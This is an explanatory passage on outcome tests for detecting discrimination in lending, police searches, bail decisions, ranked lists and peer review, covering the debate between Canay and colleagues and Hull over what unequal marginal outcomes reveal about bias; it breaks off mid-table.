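Outcome tests look for unfair treatment in what happens after a decision, so nobody has to say what a person would have been like as a member of another group. The economist Gary Becker proposed the idea in 1957, reasoning that a lender who holds one group to a higher standard must pass up good loans to that group. Suppose a bank requires at least a 70 percent chance of repayment from applicants in group 0 but at least 80 percent from those in group 1. It then refuses people in group 1 who would repay 79 percent of the time. If it gave them 100 of the loans that now go to group 0 borrowers with a 70 percent chance of repaying, about nine more loans would be repaid. The double standard costs the bank money. It can also be detected in the bank's records, because the borrowers it only just accepts from group 1 repay more often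 than those it only just accepts from group 0.

### Why averages mislead

The simplest outcome test compares repayment among all borrowers in each group. It is popular because it needs no data on applicants' characteristics, so it avoids the omitted-variable bias of benchmark tests. But Becker's argument is about the applicant a lender only just approves, who can be quite different from the average borrower.

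In the lending example, the equal-risk rule requires a 70 percent chance of repayment from everyone. Approved applicants in group 0 have scores from 600 to 700 and chances of repayment from 70 to 90 percent, so on average 80 percent repay. Approved applicants in group 1 have scores only from 650 to 670 and chances from 70 to 74 percent, so on average 72 percent repay. The simple outcome test would indicate that the bank is stricter with group 0 even though both groups face the same standard, an error known as the problem of infra-marginality.

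The test can also misidentify which group faces the stricter standard. If the bank raised group 1's cut-off to 660, it would require a 72 percent chance of repayment from group 1 and 70 percent from group 0. Average repayment would be 73 percent in group 1 and remain 80 percent in group 0, so the test would still indicate discrimination against group 0.

Low and Pistaferri (2025), in *Outcome Tests and Screening Errors*, argue that averages can mislead even when two groups have the same distribution of risk. In their example, officials assessing disability benefit claims are stricter with women, rejecting 67 percent of them and 53 percent of men. Half of the applicants of each sex are truly disabled. An outcome test comparing the share of rejected applicants who go on to work would find 57 percent for both sexes and miss the discrimination.

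That result depends on officials making poor predictions, however. Under the example's assumptions, when officials give applicants a 10 percent chance of being disabled, about 58 percent of them are disabled. If the predictions were accurate and had the same distribution for both sexes, a stricter standard for women would always make the share of disabled people higher among rejected women than among rejected men. The average test would then correctly show that women faced the stricter standard.

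### Defining the test at the margin

Hull defines the marginal outcome test with one main assumption about the decision-maker, who must act as if ranking people from most to least suitable. The decision-maker approves everyone above some point in the ranking and is indifferent about people exactly at it. The ranking may rest on careful prediction, intuition or prejudice. Let V be a person's place in it, with V = 0 at the point of indifference. The test concerns the gap

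β = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | V = 0, A = 0] − E[Y(1) − Y(0) | V = 0, A = 1].

The decision-maker passes the test if β = 0. In lending, each term is the repayment rate among applicants whom the bank only just accepts. A negative β means that group 1 must meet the higher standard. If Y is a bad outcome, such as a new arrest, the signs reverse.

Each term is a marginal treatment effect, the average effect of a decision on people at one position in the ranking. Calculating this effect at every position gives a curve for each group. Let m be the share of an applicant's group that the bank ranks ahead of them. If the bank ranks applicants within each group by credit score, the curves are

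0.90 − 0.4m for group 0, and 0.74 − 0.4m for group 1.

The top applicant in group 0, with a score of 700, has m = 0 and a 90 percent chance of repaying. When the bank approves half of group 0, the margin is at m = 0.5, where the chance of repaying is 70 percent. The repayment rate among all borrowers is the average height of the curve between m = 0 and the margin.

| Rule | All borrowers, group 0 | All borrowers, group 1 | Marginal borrowers, group 0 | Marginal borrowers, group 1 |
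|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-risk | 80% | 72% | 70% | 70% |
| Group-blind | 82.5% | 69.5% | 75% | 65% |
| Counterfactually fair | 84% | 68% | 78% | 62% |

The average comparison shows a gap under the equal-risk rule, although the marginal comparison shows none, and it overstates the gap under the group-blind rule. It measures the third gap correctly only because the bank approves equal shares of both groups and the two curves are parallel.

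Real auditors do not have these curves. They have no outcomes for refused applicants or for cars that police never searched. They see outcomes for approved people but cannot tell which of those people were marginal. Anwar and Fang (2005) point out in *An Alternative Test of Racial Prejudice in Motor Vehicle Searches* that identifying marginal cases would require knowing everything the decision-maker took into account. Experiments that shift approval rates are rare, so researchers have looked for other ways to estimate outcomes at the margin.

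### Police searches and the behaviour of drivers

Much of this work concerns police searches of cars, where D = 1 is a search and Y = 1 means that officers found contraband. A search is unwelcome, so discrimination against a group now means searching its members on weaker evidence. Officers who do this will find contraband less often on the group's marginal members than on those of other groups.

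Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, proposed a model in which infra-marginality disappears. Drivers decide whether to carry drugs, and police decide whom to search. If one type of driver carried drugs more often than others, police would search that type more, which would deter some of those drivers from carrying. In equilibrium, unprejudiced police find drugs equally often on every type of driver they search. The average success rate of searches for a group then equals the marginal one, so an auditor can compare averages.

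The working-paper version (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 1999) covers 1,582 searches of motorists in Maryland, 63 percent of whom were Black. Police found drugs in 34 percent of searches of Black motorists, 32 percent for white motorists and 11 percent for Hispanic motorists. The difference between Black and white motorists could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33), but the low rate for Hispanic motorists could not. Under the model's assumptions, these rates indicate prejudice against Hispanic motorists but not against Black motorists. Knowles and colleagues add that this conclusion depends on which drug finds the police value.

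In the model, every driver whom police search is equally likely to carry drugs, so nothing an officer notices about a driver is informative. Anwar and Fang object that, under the guidelines, troopers should consider a driver's demeanour and whatever is in plain view. If guilty drivers behave more suspiciously than innocent ones, the infra-marginality problem returns. Dharmapala and Ross (2003) generalised the model and, according to Anwar and Fang's summary, later argued that the test also fails if police do not see every potential carrier or if some drug offences are more serious than others.

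Anwar and Fang's own test compares officers of different races. In their model, a trooper searches a motorist when the chance of finding contraband exceeds the trooper's threshold. A prejudiced trooper has a lower threshold for some groups of motorists. Some troopers may search more readily than others, but without prejudice, their ranking by readiness to search should be the same for motorists of every race. Anwar and Fang used Florida Highway Patrol records from 2000 and 2001.

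| Troopers | Share of stopped motorists searched: white / Black / Hispanic | Searches that found contraband: white / Black / Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.96% / 1.74% / 1.61% | 24.3% / 19.9% / 8.5% |
| Hispanic | 0.76% / 1.21% / 0.99% | 26.0% / 20.8% / 14.3% |
| Black | 0.27% / 0.35% / 0.28% | 39.4% / 26.0% / 21.0% |

White troopers searched most often and Black troopers least often, whatever the motorist's race. The order was reversed for search success rates, again for every group of motorists. Anwar and Fang therefore found no evidence that troopers of one race were more prejudiced than troopers of another. Their test cannot detect prejudice that all troopers share, because shared prejudice would leave the order unchanged.

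Other tests of Florida searches give different results. Across all troopers, searches succeeded 25.1 percent of the time for white motorists, 20.9 percent for Black motorists and 11.5 percent for Hispanic motorists. Under the model of Knowles and colleagues, these differences would indicate prejudice against both minorities. The economist Mason applied a different test to the patrol's data and found bias against African American men and Latino drivers by officers of every race, a pattern the ranking comparison could miss. These disagreements come from the assumptions that link average success rates to success rates at the margin.

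### Judges who differ in leniency

Bail decisions sometimes come close to the ideal experiment. If a court assigns judges to cases more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others, an auditor can study the defendants whose release depended on which judge they got.

Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants of one race. The stricter judge releases 600, and police rearrest 100 of them before trial. The more lenient judge releases 700, and police rearrest 125. If the lenient judge releases everyone the stricter judge would have released, the 100 extra people account for the 25 extra rearrests. The rearrest rate among defendants whom only the lenient judge would release is therefore 25 percent. Repeating this calculation for each race and for many judges gives the curves of marginal effects.

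Arnold, Dobbie and Yang applied this method to court records from Miami and Philadelphia in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*. In the 2017 version of the study, release raised the chance of rearrest by 24.6 percentage points for marginal white defendants and by 4.9 points for marginal Black defendants, though the latter increase could be due to chance. The gap of 19.8 points (the figures are rounded) suggests that judges released white defendants who were much riskier than the Black defendants they detained. The gap hardly changed when Arnold and colleagues adjusted for differences in alleged crimes and criminal histories. An ordinary regression suggested, if anything, bias against white defendants.

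The estimate depends on two conditions besides random assignment. First, judges must differ in leniency by small steps, because a large step between two judges brings in defendants who are not marginal. Arnold and colleagues calculate that this could distort their estimate by at most 1.1 points, far less than the gap. Second, the estimate averages over the margins of strict and lenient judges, and it must give each judge's margin the same weight for both races. Otherwise, part of the gap could come from comparing white defendants at lenient judges' margins with Black defendants at strict ones. This second condition holds if a judge's measured leniency is linearly related to release, as it appears to be in these data.

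The more doubtful assumption is that all judges rank defendants in the same way and differ only in where they draw the line. In the invented court, the lenient judge might release 150 people whom the strict judge would detain, but detain 50 whom the strict judge would release. If police would rearrest 30 of the 150 and 5 of the 50, the records would again show 100 extra releases and 25 extra arrests. The method would again give a rate of 25 percent, although the true rates are 20 percent for the 150 and 10 percent for the 50.

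Hull considers this a real concern because judges probably vary in how well they predict misconduct. He describes a later study of bail decisions that lets judges differ in skill but assumes particular statistical distributions for the information they receive. Another way to avoid the shared-ranking assumption is to study one decision-maker whose strictness varies over time. Researchers did this with Texas state troopers and got similar estimates when they compared different troopers, which suggests that the assumption was reasonable there.

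### Inferring the bar from a model

If nothing shifts the margin, an auditor can try to infer the bar from approval and success rates, but many bars fit the same rates. Suppose a bank approves 10 percent of a group, and 72 percent of those borrowers repay. Their individual chances of repaying might be spread evenly from 70 to 74 percent, as in the equal-risk example, which would put the bar at 70 percent. Or they might be spread evenly from 50 to 94 percent, which would put the bar at 50 percent.

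The threshold test deals with this by assuming a particular form for the distribution of risk. It then uses differences between places in the outcomes of stops to estimate the distributions and the thresholds together. *Testing for Racial Discrimination in Police Searches of Motor Vehicles* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2017) applied the test to traffic stops. The test estimates a separate standard of evidence for each race, which is more informative than a finding of bias or no bias.

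The method's weakness is that it assumes a form for the distributions. Gaebler and Goel note that the estimates are sensitive to the exact model and that the data alone do not determine them. More records from the same places would reduce statistical uncertainty but would not show that the assumed distributions were right.

### Combining the benchmark and outcome tests

Gaebler and Goel offer a simpler method that relies on a weaker assumption. Their robust outcome test indicates discrimination against a group only if the lender approves that group less often and the group's borrowers repay more often. The first condition is a benchmark test with no adjustments, and the second is the simple outcome test. Either test can be wrong on its own, but under the assumption they cannot both wrongly indicate discrimination against the same group.

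Let R be the chance of repayment given everything the lender knows about an applicant, and suppose the lender approves applicants in group a when R is at least t(a). Discrimination here means that t(0) and t(1) differ. The theorem assumes that the share of group 1 among applicants with the same R, P(A = 1 | R = r), either never falls or never rises as r increases. In its basic form, it also assumes that both groups have applicants at every level of risk. If

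0 < P(D = 1 | A = 1) < P(D = 1 | A = 0) and

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = 1) > P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = 0),

then t(1) > t(0).

To see why, suppose that group 1's bar is really no higher than group 0's. There are two cases:

- If group 1 is the better risk overall, the monotonicity condition ensures that at least as large a share of group 1 clears any given bar. Group 1's actual bar is no higher, so its approval rate cannot be lower, and the benchmark test does not point to discrimination against it.
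- If group 0 is the better risk overall, the condition ensures that, among people above any given bar, those in group 0 repay at least as often. Lowering group 1's bar can only reduce its average repayment, so the outcome test does not point to discrimination against group 1.

At least one test is therefore right in each case, so when the tests agree, the auditor can accept their result without knowing which one to rely on.

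The monotonicity condition roughly requires that good and bad risks be equally hard to tell apart in both groups. Gaebler and Goel give an example that violates it in *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*. A lender approves applicants from two groups if their estimated chance of repayment is at least 50 percent, but it has clearer information about the first group, so that group's estimates are more spread out. The lender approves 38 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second, and their repayment rates are 67 and 62 percent, respectively. The robust test would wrongly indicate that the first group faces a higher bar.

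To find out how common such cases are, Gaebler and Goel estimated risk distributions for loan applicants, defendants with COMPAS scores, pedestrians stopped by New York police, and law students. When they compared Black and Hispanic people with white people, the condition held approximately in all four settings but exactly in none. They then simulated decisions with many combinations of bars for the two groups. The robust test almost always identified the right group when its result was conclusive, and it was nearly always inconclusive when the bars were equal. The simple outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that the simulated decision-maker favoured. The results were similar when approval became gradually more likely as risk improved.

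These checks are encouraging but indirect. Gaebler and Goel lacked some of the information that the real decision-makers had, and outcomes were often missing for people who got the unfavourable decision. The simulations also treat the estimated risks as the true ones. If lenders or officers have private information that is more revealing about one group, the real distributions could violate the condition more seriously than the estimated ones do.

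The test also misses a lot of discrimination when groups differ greatly in overall risk. Under both the equal-risk and group-blind rules in the lending example, group 1 has a lower approval rate and a lower repayment rate, so the test is inconclusive. That is correct for the equal-risk rule, but the group-blind rule applies unequal bars, 75 percent for group 0 and 65 percent for group 1. The test would detect discrimination against group 1 only if the double standard were extreme. For example, if the bank required a 72 percent chance of repayment from group 1, the test would detect discrimination only if the bank accepted people in group 0 with less than a 56 percent chance.

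Gaebler and Goel applied the test to searches during 2.8 million police stops in California in 2022. They used 56 agencies that had each stopped at least 1,000 Black, 1,000 Hispanic and 1,000 white people. They left out stops based on a known warrant or parole status, consensual encounters and stops at schools. Since a search is unwelcome, the test flags an agency when its officers search a minority group more often than white people but find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. It flagged 33 agencies for searches of Black people and 32 for searches of Hispanic people, and was inconclusive for nearly all the rest.

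The simple outcome test would have indicated that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people. Gaebler and Goel consider this implausible, given earlier research on policing. The simulations give independent evidence that the simple test makes this kind of error, which matters because implausibility alone would be a poor reason to reject a test.

In California, agencies recorded many details only when officers carried out a search, so Gaebler and Goel could not check the monotonicity condition there. They rely on the condition being approximately true in New York, but the New York data cover pedestrians, and most of the California stops involved vehicles. The test covers only the decision to search, not the decision to stop. It also doesn't measure how far apart the bars are, so the double standards at the 33 flagged agencies could range from slight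 to severe.

### Testing a ranked list

Many systems, such as search engines and recruitment sites, rank people without approving or refusing anyone. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu, 2021) extends Becker's argument to these cases. A ranker who cares only about outcomes puts the candidates with the best expected outcomes first. If so, an auditor should be unable to improve the list by systematically swapping people from different groups.

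Let Y(a) and Y(b) be the outcomes of the candidates in places a and b, where a is nearer the top. For an unbiased ranker,

E[Y(a) − Y(b) | G] ≥ 0

for every arrangement G of the groups in the list. With one man and one woman, the higher-placed candidate must do at least as well on average both when the man comes first and when the woman does. If the lending bank ranked everyone by credit score, the list would fail. An applicant in group 1 with a score of 621 would come just above one in group 0 with 620, but would be about 10 percentage points less likely to repay.

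Roth and colleagues prove that an auditor who sees only outcomes and group membership by rank can test nothing beyond these inequalities, because any data that satisfy them could have come from an unbiased ranker with suitable information. The auditor needs to compare only neighbouring ranks, since the other comparisons follow by addition.

The method does not require finding people the ranker was indifferent between, but a form of infra-marginality remains. If the candidate in first place is much better than the one in second, a small bias against the first candidate's group would not reverse their order. This problem shrinks as lists get longer and neighbouring candidates become more alike. Position can also affect outcomes directly, because people click more on items near the top. The auditor has to correct for this, ideally with an experiment that shuffles the order.

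Roth and colleagues tried the test on InstaJobs, a LinkedIn algorithm that decided which users to notify about a job, and found that it ranked men too low. The algorithm scored users on how likely they were to apply and to attract a recruiter's attention. For about 193,000 jobs, the researchers turned these scores into ranked lists of up to 11 people. When a woman was ranked immediately above a man, the man had the better average outcome at all ten positions they compared, and the difference was statistically significant at eight. When a man was ranked immediately above a woman, he also did better on average, as the higher-ranked person should.

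The researchers could confirm this because they also had the scores, which outside auditors normally lack. Men had better outcomes than women with the same score. For an approval algorithm, the equivalent check compares outcomes at the cut-off score. Hull shows that the marginal outcome test then amounts to a test of calibration at that score.

### An application to peer review

Academic peer review is unusual because rejected work often has an observable outcome. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) studies ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. Reviewers score each paper, and a senior reviewer called an area chair decides unclear cases. Of 31,711 submissions between 2019 and 2025, 10,416 were near the borderline.

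Among borderline papers with the same scores, area chairs accepted those without an author from a top-25 institution less often, by 0.5 percentage points in one part of the data and 1.6 in the other. Neither gap was statistically significant under a stricter test, but the 2026 gap was 2.8 points and was significant under that test. It was 3.4 points among papers whose authors had posted a public draft before the decision, and 0.2 points among the rest. Review at ICLR is meant to be anonymous, but a public draft can reveal the authors, so this difference is suggestive evidence that area chairs responded to who wrote the papers.

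Ibrahim and colleagues then adapted the robust outcome test. If papers from less prestigious institutions had faced a higher bar, both the accepted and the rejected ones should have done better afterwards than other papers with the same scores and the same decision. They measured citations, novelty, influence on later work and, for rejected papers, where they eventually appeared. Across 27 comparisons by prestige, country and gender, they found no outcome gap that matched a gap in acceptance. Papers from less prestigious institutions received fewer citations than their counterparts, whether accepted or rejected.

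The comparison by country shows why the robust test also considers acceptance rates. Accepted papers from outside Western, rich and democratic countries received more citations than other accepted papers with the same scores, so a simple outcome test would have indicated discrimination against them. But area chairs had accepted papers from outside these countries at least as often as other papers and, if anything, slightly more often.

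The study departs from Gaebler and Goel's theorem by adjusting for reviewers' scores and by using stand-ins for quality. Ten of the 27 comparisons, including those for gender and citations, gave no usable estimate, and there were too few borderline papers to study intersections such as prestige and country together. The most serious problem is that prestige attracts citations. Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for authors' earlier citations, but any remaining advantage would make papers from famous institutions look better than they are and could hide a stricter standard for everyone else. An area chair who used prestige as an accurate guide to quality would also produce no outcome gap at the margin, even though anonymous review is meant to prevent decisions based on prestige.

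## Whether unequal marginal outcomes show bias

Outcomes for people at the edge of approval are hard to estimate. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020) argue in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* that even a perfectly measured gap in these outcomes between groups may not reveal whether a decision-maker is biased. Other economists disagree, largely because they define bias differently.

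The debate is mostly about bail, where the outcome is misconduct before trial, such as missing a court date or committing another crime. The gap here is marginal misconduct in group 0 minus marginal misconduct in group 1. Because misconduct is a bad outcome, a positive gap suggests bias against group 1, the reverse of what it suggests in lending.

### A judge who weighs more than risk

In the model of Canay and colleagues, a judge compares the risk of releasing a defendant with the benefit. For a defendant in group a with other characteristics x, the rule is

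release if risk(a, x) ≤ benefit(a, x).

Risk is the average amount of misconduct that releasing such people would cause. The benefit has three parts:

benefit = cost of detention + errors + taste.

The harms of detention include a crowded jail, a lost job or a disrupted family. Taste is the judge's preference for releasing some kinds of people. Errors are differences between the judge's prediction and the true risk. Suppose a judge releases anyone she thinks has a risk of 28 percent or less, and underestimates some defendants' risk by 5 points. She then releases those defendants at true risks of up to 33 percent, as if she were willing to accept 5 more points of risk to release them. Errors in the analyst's data have the same effect. If a judge worries mainly about violence and the data count every missed court date as misconduct, the recorded risk differs from the risk she considered.

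Bias can mean that, among people with the same x, taste depends on the group, or more broadly that the whole benefit does. Under either meaning, Canay and colleagues' first theorem shows that the gap can be positive, negative or zero whether the judge is unbiased, biased for every x, or biased only for some. This holds even if risk and benefit change smoothly and steadily with x.

A hypothetical court illustrates the theorem. Let x be the number of years a defendant has held their current job. The risk, in percent, is 44 − 2x in group 0 and 52 − 2x in group 1. Four judges all think a steady job is a reason not to detain someone, and they all put the benefit of releasing a group 0 defendant at 12 + 2x. Their marginal defendant in group 0, for whom risk equals benefit, has therefore held their job for 8 years and has a risk of 28 percent. The judges differ only in how they treat group 1.

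| Judge | Benefit for group 1 | Job tenure of marginal defendant, group 1 | Marginal risk, group 0 | Marginal risk, group 1 | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 + 2x (same as group 0) | 10 years | 28% | 32% | Bias against group 0 |
| B | 8 + 2x (4 points lower) | 11 years | 28% | 30% | Bias against group 0 |
| C | 4 + 2x (8 points lower) | 12 years | 28% | 28% | No bias |
| D | 2x (12 points lower) | 13 years | 28% | 26% | Bias against group 1 |

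The test gives the correct result only for Judge D. Judge A ignores group membership when weighing the benefit of release, but fails the test. Judges B and C both value release less for group 1 at every length of employment, but the test indicates the opposite bias for B and no bias for C.

The errors arise because the judges accept more risk from people who have held their jobs longer. At any given job tenure, defendants in group 1 are riskier, so those at the margin have longer tenures, and Judge A accepts more risk from them for that reason. The test fails even if job tenure has the same distribution in both groups, because only the marginal defendants matter. Researchers usually worry instead about hidden factors that are more common in one group.

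The judge doesn't have to care about jobs either. A judge who overestimated how much a steady job reduces risk could make the same decisions as Judge A, even if she made the same mistake about both groups.

### What makes the test valid

The second theorem restricts the benefit so that it depends only on the judge and the defendant's group. Every marginal defendant in group a then has a risk equal to benefit(a), and

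gap = benefit(0) − benefit(1).

If a judge ignored job tenure and released people with risks of up to 28 percent in group 0 and 24 percent in group 1, the gap would be 4 points. This correctly measures the direction and size of the bias. In Becker's account, it is how much extra misconduct the judge is willing to accept to favour group 0.

Economists call this restricted version the Extended Roy Model and the unrestricted one the Generalized Roy Model. The Becker Friedman Institute explains in a summary that both are named after A. D. Roy, who in 1951 described people choosing between hunting and fishing based on their skills.

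Even in the restricted model, the gap could have causes other than prejudice. A 4-point gap could arise because the judge overestimates group 1's risk by 4 points or thinks detention does less harm to people in that group.

The restriction excludes a lot of ordinary behaviour. An analyst can adjust for characteristics in the court's records, but nothing that only the judge sees may affect the benefit. Canay and colleagues explain that bail judges must therefore not be biased against people because of their speech, weight, disability or demeanour. Any racial bias must be the same size whatever these characteristics are. Errors in predicting or recording misconduct must not vary with these characteristics either, and judges must not consider job losses or family disruption that the analyst cannot observe.

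Some of these conditions may not hold. Canay and colleagues cite evidence from a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues that judges overestimate the risk of defendants who face a serious charge but have little criminal history. Most US jurisdictions also instruct judges to consider how serious any misconduct might be, which a yes-or-no measure leaves out.

The restriction is more believable for loan officers, who may have a clear financial target and detailed data on earlier borrowers, than for some colleges. A college may admit some children of alumni because it expects donations, while the analyst measures only graduation or earnings and does not know which applicants have alumni parents.

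Much of the earlier work relies on the same restriction, including the models of police searches by Knowles and colleagues and by Anwar and Fang. The robust test of Gaebler and Goel also assumes that each group faces a fixed risk threshold. Combining benchmark and outcome tests therefore still requires justifying this assumption.

An analyst could instead assume that risk depends on x but not on group. Suppose risk in the invented court were 44 − 2x in both groups. Judge B's marginal defendants would then have risks of 28 percent in group 0 and 26 percent in group 1. The test would correctly indicate bias against group 1, though the gap of 2 points would be half the difference in benefits. Canay and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the test identifies the direction of bias correctly if any bias is against the same group at every x and the risk and benefit curves have suitable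 shapes. But this assumption is also strong, because it requires the judge to know everything that makes risk differ between groups.

In *Comment on Canay, Mogstad, and Mountjoy*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2020) defend their finding of bias against Black defendants in Miami and Philadelphia. They reply that their critics use an incomplete definition of bias, and that the test is valid under the definition they use themselves. According to Canay and colleagues, that definition counts a judge as biased against group 1 if she sees a greater benefit in releasing her marginal defendant from group 0 than the one from group 1. Since a marginal defendant's risk equals the benefit of release, the gap in risk between the two marginal defendants equals the difference in benefit.

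The two marginal defendants may differ in more than their group. For Judge A, the definition compares someone who has held a job for 8 years with someone who has held one for 10. Under this definition she is biased against group 0, even though she would see the same benefit in releasing two people with equal tenure. Becker's theory, by contrast, was about workers who were identical apart from their group. The new definition makes the test valid almost by construction, so it needs a separate argument for why a difference between these two defendants amounts to bias.

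### Bias as a departure from accurate prediction

Hull supplies such an argument. He assumes that the judge has a mandate, which in bail cases is to limit misconduct, and asks whether her decisions could have come from carrying it out accurately. She engages in accurate statistical discrimination if there is some information S for which her ranking of defendants matches an accurate prediction of misconduct, with one threshold t for everyone:

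release if E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A, S] ≤ t.

Hull calls a decision-maker's decisions racially biased if no possible information S yields predictions that fit her ranking. The predictions may use group membership, and the analyst does not have to know what information she actually used.

A non-zero gap always proves bias in this sense. If a judge's predictions are accurate, 28 percent of the defendants to whom she assigns a 28 percent risk will misbehave, whichever group they belong to. If she also applies a 28 percent threshold to everyone, marginal misconduct must be 28 percent in both groups.

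Following Becker, Hull defines canonical taste-based discrimination as the case where a decision-maker predicts outcomes accurately but applies a different threshold to each group. The gap in marginal outcomes then equals the difference between the two thresholds, t(0) − t(1), so it cannot be zero.

The curves of marginal effects, which show how much misconduct the next defendant released from each group would cause, provide further evidence. Hull proves that a judge's decisions are consistent with accurate predictions, with either one threshold or one for each group, if and only if both curves rise throughout. An accurate judge releases the least risky people first, so her curves must rise. Conversely, suppose the curves rise, and let S be each defendant's place in the judge's ranking. An accurate prediction based on S and group then ranks the members of each group as the judge did, and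 the height of each group's curve at the margin is that group's threshold.

Together, the gap and the slopes allow Hull to classify judges:

| | Equal marginal outcomes | Unequal marginal outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Both curves rise throughout | Accurate statistical discrimination | Canonical taste-based discrimination |
| At least one curve does not | Biased beliefs | Biased beliefs |

Equal marginal outcomes therefore do not show that a judge is unbiased if one of her curves falls. "Biased beliefs" is a residual category that includes stereotypes as well as accurate predictions of something outside the mandate, such as which defendants would lose their jobs. A flat stretch in a curve is a borderline case, because a judge could produce one by correctly judging several people to be equally risky and choosing among them at random.

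These labels describe decisions, not motives. Suppose the best prediction of a defendant's risk is the average of two numbers, the group's overall risk and a noisy estimate from the defendant's file. The true overall risk in group 1 is 30 percent. A prejudiced judge knows this but sets a threshold of 24 percent for group 1 and 28 percent for group 0. She releases people in group 1 whose file estimate is 18 percent or less, since the average of 30 and 18 is 24. An unprejudiced judge applies a threshold of 28 percent to everyone but wrongly believes that group 1's overall risk is 38 percent. She also releases people in group 1 whose file estimate is 18 percent or less, since the average of 38 and 18 is 28. If the two judges treat group 0 identically, we can't tell from their decisions which one is prejudiced.

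*Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point more generally, describing sets of preferences and beliefs that produce the same level of discrimination. Hull accepts that rising curves and a gap show only that a judge acts as if she had different thresholds, but he still considers the classification useful for policy. A gap might justify giving judges algorithmic predictions or training on implicit bias, while a falling curve suggests that judges are seriously mispredicting risk or misunderstanding their mandate.

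Hull's definition gives a different verdict from those of Canay and colleagues on three of the four judges in the invented court. Judge C releases people who have held a job for at least 8 years if they are in group 0, or at least 12 years if they are in group 1. These are exactly the defendants with a risk of 28 percent or less. She sees less benefit in releasing members of group 1, but she is unbiased under Hull's definition because a judge who cared only about misconduct and treated equal risks equally would make the same decisions. Judge B also sees less benefit in releasing members of group 1, but under Hull's definition she is biased against group 0, because her marginal defendants have risks of 28 percent in group 0 and 30 percent in group 1.

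Judge A, who sees the same benefit in releasing people with equal job tenure, acts as if her thresholds were 28 percent for group 0 and 32 percent for group 1. Hull's definition counts this as bias against group 0. Calling it "racial bias" seems strained if she does this out of concern about jobs. But if the law tells her to consider only misconduct, a defendant in group 0 with a risk of 30 percent can fairly object that she releases equally risky people in group 1.

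### Which information counts

The definitions used by Canay and colleagues compare people who share the same characteristics x, so the result depends on what x includes. Hull's definition depends only on whether some information would make the decisions accurate. He argues that specifying x can be difficult even in principle, because judges interview defendants and differ in what they notice.

His example is an inattentive judge. Suppose that defendants with a certain criminal record have an average risk of 25 percent, and one interview question would separate them into a half with a risk of 15 percent and a half with a risk of 35 percent. The judge forgets to ask it, so she predicts 25 percent for all of them, which is correct given the record alone. She uses a threshold of 28 percent for everyone and therefore releases them all.

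If x includes the missing answer, the model of Canay and colleagues attributes the judge's ignorance to the benefit of release:

- For the safer defendants, the benefit is 28 + (15 − 25) = 18 percent.
- For the riskier defendants, the benefit is 28 + (35 − 25) = 38 percent.

The benefit now varies within a group, so the second theorem no longer applies and the test counts as uninformative. Hull thinks this conclusion is wrong for a judge who predicts accurately from what she knows and applies one threshold. She passes under his definition, where S is the criminal record.

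The example is persuasive if x means everything a judge could have found out, but Canay and colleagues introduce x as the characteristics the judge observes. If x leaves out an answer she never heard, her benefit is 28 percent for everyone, and their second theorem also validates the test. The example therefore mainly shows how much the conclusion depends on what x includes, which an outside analyst may be unable to decide.

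Hull's approach avoids that choice, but it can be too lenient. A judge might read the files of group 0 carefully and skim those of group 1. She would pass as long as she predicted accurately from what she read and used the same threshold for both groups. Yet a defendant in group 1 with a risk of 15 percent might stay in jail because she estimated 30 percent from a skimmed file. Most people would consider that unfair to the group, even though the judge's predictions are accurate on average.

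Hull observed that if the curves rise and x is unspecified, one can adopt the Extended Roy Model without ruling out any of the judge's decisions. In a 2022 revision, Canay and colleagues object that fitting the data does not establish that a model is true. Rising curves fit both the restricted and the unrestricted model, but the gap equals the difference in benefits only in the restricted one. The invented court supports their objection. All four judges weigh job tenure, yet their curves still rise because each releases the longest-employed and least risky members of a group first.

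Both sides' theorems are correct. Hull's definition is the relevant one for judging whether a judge's decisions fit her mandate, and a gap in marginal outcomes is strong evidence that they do not. Without the restriction that Canay and colleagues describe, a gap proves little about whether she would value the release of two otherwise identical people differently because of their race. Canay and colleagues keep these distinctions in the version of their paper published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2024, which they now present as a methodological blueprint for researchers who want to use outcome tests.

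The dispute also affects audits of more than one attribute. Hull points out that the restriction cannot hold for both race and sex if a judge's standards depend on both, because the benefit in the racial comparison would then vary with sex. Court records normally include sex, so an analyst can compare races separately among men and among women, but cannot do the same for a trait that only the judge sees.

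### When people respond to the rule

*Outcome Tests for Policies* (Lee, Pai and Vohra, 2021) raises a separate objection, which applies even if the decision-maker cares only about the stated outcome. If an unprejudiced institution announces a rule and commits to it, knowing that people will adjust their behaviour, its best rule can produce unequal marginal outcomes.

Suppose a bank earns $300 on each repaid loan and loses $700 on each default, so it breaks even when 70 percent of borrowers repay. Applicants in group 0 behave the same way whatever the cut-off. The bank therefore sets their cut-off where marginal borrowers repay 70 percent of the time.

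In group 1, a higher cut-off encourages applicants to improve their finances. Suppose marginal borrowers repay 80 percent of the time at the current cut-off. Raising it slightly would exclude ten borrowers, of whom eight would have repaid, and cost the bank 8 × $300 − 2 × $700 = $1,000. But if the change also led one approved borrower to repay instead of defaulting, the bank would gain $1,000. The two effects cancel, so the bank has no reason to move the cut-off.

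The bank cares only about profit, yet its marginal borrowers repay 70 percent of the time in group 0 and 80 percent in group 1. The marginal outcome test would indicate bias against group 1, and the policy would also be biased under Hull's definition, because the bank applies different thresholds to individual risk. This does not settle whether the policy is fair. The bank denies a loan to a group 1 applicant with a 75 percent chance of repaying, because refusing such applicants improves the behaviour of others in the group.

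Lee and colleagues derive a corrected test that includes these responses. For a lender that cares only about the loans it makes, the test compares the total change in repaid loans with the total change in defaults when the cut-off moves:

| Effect of a slightly higher cut-off | Repaid loans, group 0 | Defaults, group 0 | Repaid loans, group 1 | Defaults, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten marginal borrowers excluded | −7 | −3 | −8 | −2 |
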